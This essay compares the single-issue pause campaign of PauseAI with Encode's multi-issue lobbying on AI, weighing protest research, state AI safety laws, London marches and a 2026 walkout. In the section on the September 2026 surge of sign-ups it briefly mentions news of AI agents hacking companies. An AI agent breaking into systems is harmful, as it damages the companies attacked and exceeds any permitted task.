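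Fuller also describes some of the better evidence for the radical flank effect. In the 1950s, white officials in the Deep South treated the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, as too radical to tolerate. When newer groups began organising sit-ins in the early 1960s, the NAACP looked moderate by comparison, and donations to it increased tenfold over the next several years. Its own goals also became more radical. But donations might have risen anyway as civil rights became the leading issue in American politics.

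Both examples support PauseAI US's theory. But in both, people in power who disliked the bold demand were willing to back a milder one, and Leicht can't find such people in Congress today. Encode's bills could be that milder demand if legislators see them as an alternative to a pause. If legislators see them as a first step towards a pause, PauseAI's activity could make Encode's work harder.

### Experiments on politicians and the public

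Wouters and Walgrave (2017), in *Demonstrating Power*, tested the four qualities that da Rui and Fournes borrow from Charles Tilly. They showed Belgian national and regional politicians television news reports about a demonstration and varied, from one politician to another, how worthy, united, numerous and committed the protesters seemed. They then asked the politicians how important they considered the issue, what position they took and what they intended to do about it.

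Numbers and unity had the strongest effects. This supports PauseAI's plan to show politicians a large group of people who all want the same thing. It is weaker evidence on whether a group should have only one issue, because "unity" in the experiment meant that the protesters agreed with one another. People who fear for their jobs and people who fear extinction could count as united if they marched for the same demand. The politicians' existing opinions also strongly influenced their answers, and what a politician intends to do after watching a news report may change after a meeting with party leaders or lobbyists.

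Ozden and Glover's *What makes a protest movement successful* found a large body of evidence that high turnout helps a movement and weaker evidence that a diverse range of participants does. In Apollo Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), 120 academic experts rated infighting and a lack of clear political objectives as the most important internal threats to a movement's success. These ratings are opinions rather than measurements, and several of the experts objected that the answers depend on context.

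The best experimental evidence for a multi-issue strategy comes from climate policy. In *Combining climate, economic, and social policy builds public support for climate action in the US*, Bergquist, Mildenberger and Stokes (2020) asked Americans to judge climate packages whose contents varied at random. Support rose, especially among people of colour, when a package also included affordable housing, a $15 minimum wage or a job guarantee.

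For the two-issue model, the researchers added second issues that had more supporters than opponents. Nobody was campaigning against the packages, whereas a real bill that included a minimum wage would attract opponents who had no interest in climate change. Approving of a package in a survey also takes much less effort than joining the group that wrote it.

AI campaigners often disagree about whether talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms such as bias and disinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) studied this question in *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract From Its Immediate Harms*. In three experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate effects on society or its benefits.

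Headlines about catastrophe made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. This suggests that Encode can talk about both kinds of harm, as its students always insisted, and that PauseAI can concentrate on extinction without making the public care less about deepfakes. Participants were also more worried about immediate harms than existential ones, so a group that works on present problems has more people to recruit from.

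The experiment can't settle the whole dispute, because legislators' time and donors' money are limited, while people's concern may not be. A committee that spends its session on catastrophic risk has less time to work on bias, even if its voters care about both. A few headlines also influence people much less than years of campaigning.

### Why the results disagree

The nuclear study and the climate experiment seem to contradict each other. Protesters who raised more causes had less success against reactors, but climate packages with more in them were more popular. This is partly because the studies measured different things. A utility deciding whether to finish a reactor has to consider costs and regulators, while a survey participant only has to say whether a package sounds good.

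The additions also differed in how closely they related to the main issue. Bergquist and her colleagues added concrete benefits to a single climate package, and a job guarantee could plausibly help workers who lose their jobs in the move away from fossil fuels. Anti-nuclear activists who called for the end of capitalism asked their audience to accept a separate argument. Encode's issues are closer to the climate package, because deepfakes, whistleblowers and catastrophic risk all concern AI and the companies that make it. An AI group that took a position on abortion would be closer to those activists, whom the nuclear industry found easy to dismiss.

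The nuclear results probably apply best to local campaigns against data centres. A data centre, like a reactor, has a known site and a period in which opponents can still stop it. A campaign there may do better if people at its rallies talk only about the data centre, even if they came for different reasons. Frontier AI as a whole has no such site, and a company that loses one data centre can build another elsewhere. PauseAI's global demand therefore has more in common with the nuclear freeze, which needed two rival governments to agree to stop building nuclear weapons and never got them to do so.

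## What the AI groups have achieved

No government has adopted a pause, while Encode can point to laws in three states and one federal law. This comparison overstates Encode's success, because its demands were smaller and other organisations were always making them too.

### Encode's laws

Encode's role is easiest to establish in California, because outside organisations can formally sponsor bills there. A legislator writes and carries the bill, and the sponsors usually help draft it, find witnesses and lobby for it. In 2024 Encode Justice was one of three sponsors of SB 1047. The others were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Economic Security California Action, an economic policy group. State senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill and the legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

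Wiener and Encode succeeded the next year with SB 53, a pared-down version of SB 1047, according to the privacy group EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. SB 53 makes developers of the largest models publish safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. SB 1047 would also have required them to be able to shut their models down.

These two bills are the closest Encode's record comes to a controlled comparison. They had the same author, governor and two of the same sponsors. Encode was a multi-issue group both times, so its range of issues can't explain why one bill failed and the other passed. The size of the demand might explain it. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said in Encode's announcement that SB 53 would put into law voluntary commitments that major companies had already made.

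The companies also resisted less. Wiener wrote to Google, Meta and OpenAI in July 2025 asking for their views, and most companies stayed neutral, according to a newsletter from Project Liberty. Anthropic endorsed the bill. The newsletter also credits the Transparency Coalition with pressing for stronger disclosure rules. Economic Security California Action's *Victory! Governor Signs SB 53* (2025) names Wiener and three organisations, including Encode and the group itself, as leaders of a campaign that lasted several years. Encode was clearly one of the main groups behind SB 53, but nobody can say whether the bill would have failed without Encode's support.

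At least as many groups and people have a claim to credit for New York's RAISE Act, another law on the safety practices of frontier AI companies. Encode supported it and counts it as a win. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which had also backed the bill all session, credited parents and the bill's sponsors, state senator Andrew Gounardes and assemblymember Alex Bores. Governor Kathy Hochul approved it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendment became law in March 2026 and brought New York's rules close to California's, as IAPP's *The new frontier* explains. So SB 53 probably also shaped New York's final law.

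Encode's main success of 2026 was an Illinois law, SB 315, which goes further than disclosure by requiring frontier AI companies to have outsiders audit their safety practices. Encode says it "helped pass" the law, and its staff appeared beside Governor JB Pritzker when he signed it. This suggests that Encode lobbied seriously for the bill, though "helped pass" is a looser claim than formal sponsorship.

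All three state laws depended on the defeat of a 2025 proposal by Republicans in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Encode ran a coalition of more than 200 organisations against the moratorium, according to *California’s new AI safety law* (2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Senators had been trying to agree on a compromise until the last minute, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, so the margin is weak evidence of how close the moratorium came to passing or whether the coalition was needed. Republican governors also opposed the moratorium, and they probably had more influence on Republican senators than Encode did.

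Encode also lobbied against sexual deepfakes. In May 2025 President Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gives websites 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced the bill, and Melania Trump campaigned for it. Encode has claimed victory after months of advocating for a bipartisan bill on intimate image abuse, most likely this one. In *School District Brief*, Revanur also proposed safeguards that schools could adopt themselves, since boys as young as 13 were using deepfake tools.

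Encode Justice's earlier work was more local. The group says it contributed to ordinances restricting surveillance in Minneapolis, New Orleans and Seattle, and taught workshops to more than 20,000 students. It also says it helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI, which Trump revoked on his first day back in office, about 15 months after it was issued.

### Whether allies on one issue help on another

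Encode's strategy would have a clear advantage if people who allied with it over deepfakes later helped with catastrophic risk. Senator Ted Cruz, who sided with Encode on deepfakes, did the opposite by championing the moratorium on state AI laws. After losing the vote on it, he introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for waivers from some federal rules for up to ten years.

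New York offers better evidence that allies who join over one issue can support work on another. The parents whom the Tech Oversight Project credited supported a law on frontier AI, although parents often get involved in AI policy because they worry about their children's safety. Encode brings bereaved mothers into its coalitions, so it may have helped recruit these parents, but other groups were recruiting parents too.

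Economic Security California Action is a clearer case of an ally that stayed. It sponsored both Californian bills, and its statement on SB 53 praised both the law's safety rules and its plan to widen access to the computing power used for AI. That plan gave a group concerned with economic power its own reason to support a law that Encode wanted mainly for safety. But both bills dealt with frontier AI, so this isn't an example of an ally moving from one issue to another.

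Work on one issue helped the others more directly in the moratorium fight. The proposed ban on state AI laws threatened rules on deepfakes, children and frontier AI, so groups with little else in common had a reason to oppose it. After the Senate removed it, Encode and its allies could go ahead with SB 53. A multi-issue group was well placed to organise that coalition because it already worked with supporters of several of the threatened laws. Revanur has admitted, though, that a fight like this is the easy case for multi-issue organising.

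### PauseAI's record

PauseAI's most concrete result may have come from a demand much smaller than a pause. In August 2025 its British chapter published an open letter, signed by about 60 policymakers, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its safety commitments. The letter was addressed to Demis Hassabis, the company's head. In its coverage of the letter, TIME revealed that Google had not let the UK's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, as da Rui and Fournes point out, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro.

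The timing fits, but Google could have had other reasons to cooperate with a government institute. The letter also shows that PauseAI is less strict about its single demand in practice than in theory. PauseAI UK has since campaigned for a law on AI companies' liability for harm and for changes to a cyber security bill. Its organisers think such work makes AI safer and gives the group more influence. Encode works in a similar way, but PauseAI UK keeps its public identity tied to the pause.

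In February 2026 PauseAI held its conference at the European Parliament with Ondřej Kolář, a Czech member. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, gave the main speech, and the panellists came from four political families. Eight of the parliament's 720 members attended. Da Rui and Fournes say the conference led Brando Benifei, one of the two members who steered the EU's AI Act through parliament, to suggest extending a code of practice under the act. The extension would restrict the development of models above certain capability levels unless they met conditions. His suggestion hasn't changed the code.

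PauseAI's German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag and persuaded 152 professors to sign a statement in favour of red lines for AI. Twelve chapters also ran a joint campaign around an AI summit in India, and supporters in 14 countries sent thousands of emails to their representatives. PauseAI can therefore organise people in several countries at once, but these figures don't measure how many politicians changed their minds.

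PauseAI did all this on less than $200,000 a year, while Encode's ten staff almost certainly cost several times as much. If PauseAI had won nothing, the difference in spending would be an obvious explanation.

### Recruiting artists

One PauseAI organiser used to favour recruiting people through concerns other than extinction. He expected them to start worrying about extinction later, much as people who become vegan for the environment often start to care about animals. He found a Facebook group called "Artists Against Generative AI" with 80,000 members, and its organisers agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded to it. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention.

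After rethinking the strategy for about a year, the organiser concluded that PauseAI should put extinction first in everything it does. He thought it could still protest about other issues, as it did when Google DeepMind broke its commitments, but the signs and speeches had to explain how those issues related to extinction. He said he wasn't sure why the artists had ignored him.

One failure in one Facebook group doesn't show that artists can't be recruited. The post may have failed partly because companies had already trained their models on the artists' work, so a pause on new models would not have given them back what they had lost. A shared post is also a weak way to recruit people, and da Rui and Fournes themselves cite research showing that people usually join movements through someone they know.

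The extinction message attracted more people in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reported that tens of thousands signed up to PauseAI UK within days. There had also been news of AI agents hacking companies. The chapter's director, Joseph Miller, recalled that two people, including him, attended its first protest in 2023.

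Some existing volunteers were students. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles Laiba Rehman, an astrophysics student who has put her degree on hold to campaign and helped organise an emergency protest after Coxon's resignation. PauseAI had long argued that a movement can make use of a crisis only if it exists beforehand, and the protest was a small test of that claim. But PauseAI's extinction message had been the same for three years, so the message alone can't explain why so many people joined that month.

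### The London marches

PauseAI had more success with people who had other reasons to protest when it approached them through their own organisations. On 28 February 2026 it marched through London with Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns on AI's present harms, and several other groups. It had advertised the event as the first coalition march of AI activist groups. According to PauseAI (2026), more than 300 people walked from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta and demanded that the companies' chief executives publicly support a pause. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026) put the number in the thousands. PauseAI's figure is more believable because organisers rarely understate their own crowds.

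Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported that Fournes told the marchers they disagreed about plenty but had all concluded that AI should slow down. Da Rui and Fournes say that in a discussion after the march, people who had come because of present harms settled on a pause on their own. The Extinction Rebellion volunteer, a mother and creative worker, also wrote that the marchers were asking for a pause.

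*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) describes a marcher's mixed feelings about the event. The marcher expects superintelligence to kill everyone but is otherwise optimistic about AI, and took worries about deepfakes and jobs seriously but thought the ones about water were "dumb". People like this may be willing to march beside environmentalists once but find it hard to belong to the same group.

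By the end of the year the two groups were drawing crowds separately. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that PauseAI's rally in London on 21 November attracted around 1,000 people, making it the group's largest so far. On 5 December, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street to call for state controls on AI and on the growth of data centres.

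Pull the Plug's invitation to the December march, *Sign Up to March Against The Machines*, covers misinformation, surveillance, copyright, the environment and harm to marginalised groups. People could sign up to march in a climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union or student bloc. In the invitation, the group calls for democratic oversight and regulation but doesn't mention a pause. Its main demand is for binding citizens' assemblies on AI, in which ordinary people would hear from experts and then decide. Its supporters may have settled on a pause in February, but the group didn't adopt one as its message.

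PauseAI's November rally was more than three times the size of the joint march, but this doesn't necessarily show that it does better alone, because the September surge came in between. PauseAI UK had earlier estimated that its protests were doubling in size about every seven months, which would have predicted about 700 people in November. The extra 300 could easily have come from the surge. It is perhaps more surprising that the rally wasn't bigger. Even if "tens of thousands" of sign-ups means only 20,000, the crowd was equal to 5% of them.

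### The walkout to freeze AI

The American walkout of 20 October 2026 tried to unite multi-issue groups behind one demand. Climate activists, civil rights leaders and national trade unions founded its organiser, Irreplaceable, which launched that August. Irreplaceable reported that the number of partner organisations grew from 18 to 22 before the walkout. They included Sunrise Movement, Gen-Z for Change, Voters of Tomorrow and Campus Climate Network, which all organise young people, as well as National Nurses United, Public Citizen and the Women's March. Neither PauseAI nor Encode was listed as a partner.

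Most of these groups had spent years on other causes and could join without giving them up. In Boston, organisers expected speakers to talk about jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety, according to NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026). The students there also wanted greater public oversight of AI. Outside OpenAI's offices in San Francisco, protesters used one sign to complain about unelected technology companies and another to complain about the water that data centres use.

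The partners work on a range of issues, but nearly all of them are progressive. By contrast, Encode works with family-first conservatives, and PauseAI signed a declaration with Christian leaders. A single demand can attract people with many different reasons for supporting it and still reach only one side of politics, especially if its organisers come from that side.

Turnout seems to have been modest. Activists held events in 50 cities and on campuses, but only about two dozen people came to the one at OpenAI, KQED reported. Dozens of students joined at SUNY Purchase, a public college north of New York City, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). If there were 50 sites and they averaged 25 to 60 people each, the national total was between 1,250 and 3,000. That is a guess from two places, and a few large rallies would raise it, but the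 total would still be small given that 22 organisations backed the demand, some of them with very large memberships.

WeMove Europe, which runs online campaigns across the continent, has a petition that lists a pause as one demand among several. Someone who cares about only one demand can sign without thinking much about the others, so the petition may collect more names than a call for a pause alone. But a politician can't tell how many signers want a pause, and could grant an easier demand instead.

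### The Sanders and Casar bill

Supporters of a pause now have a bill in Congress, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in early September 2026. It would ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI. Irreplaceable linked to the bill in its call for the walkout. The bill has not become law. If both houses don't pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

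The walkout can't have caused the bill, which came almost seven weeks earlier, and neither can the surge in support after Coxon's warning on 8 September. PauseAI US had lobbied Congress for a pause and may have made the idea more familiar there. But Sanders had tried to stop data centre construction earlier in the year, so he needed little persuading. Encode deserves even less credit for the bill, since it doesn't demand a pause.

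If the bill passed, PauseAI would also have to decide how much of a success to consider it, because no American law could create an international agreement by itself.

### Why the results are hard to credit to a strategy

Encode has won more laws than PauseAI, but the number of issues each group works on may not be the reason, because they also differ in money, methods, country and the size of their demands. Taking up deepfakes would make PauseAI a multi-issue group without bringing it any closer to an international treaty, and Encode could probably still lobby for SB 315 if it dropped deepfakes.

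The record contains nothing close to a fair test of the two strategies, which would need two groups with similar money and skills asking the same legislature for equally large changes, with only one of them also working on other issues. SB 1047 and SB 53 show what can happen when one group asks for less. PauseAI has marched in London both with and without allies, but public opinion changed a lot between those marches.

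Even when a group gets what it asked for, its campaign may not be the reason. The marchers of February 2026 wanted AI companies' chief executives to support a pause. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that "we must slow the pace" at which AI models become more capable. This was less than a pause, but it was a remarkable statement from him, and PauseAI had been asking for something like it for years. It also came four days after the warning from Coxon, who had just left Anthropic.
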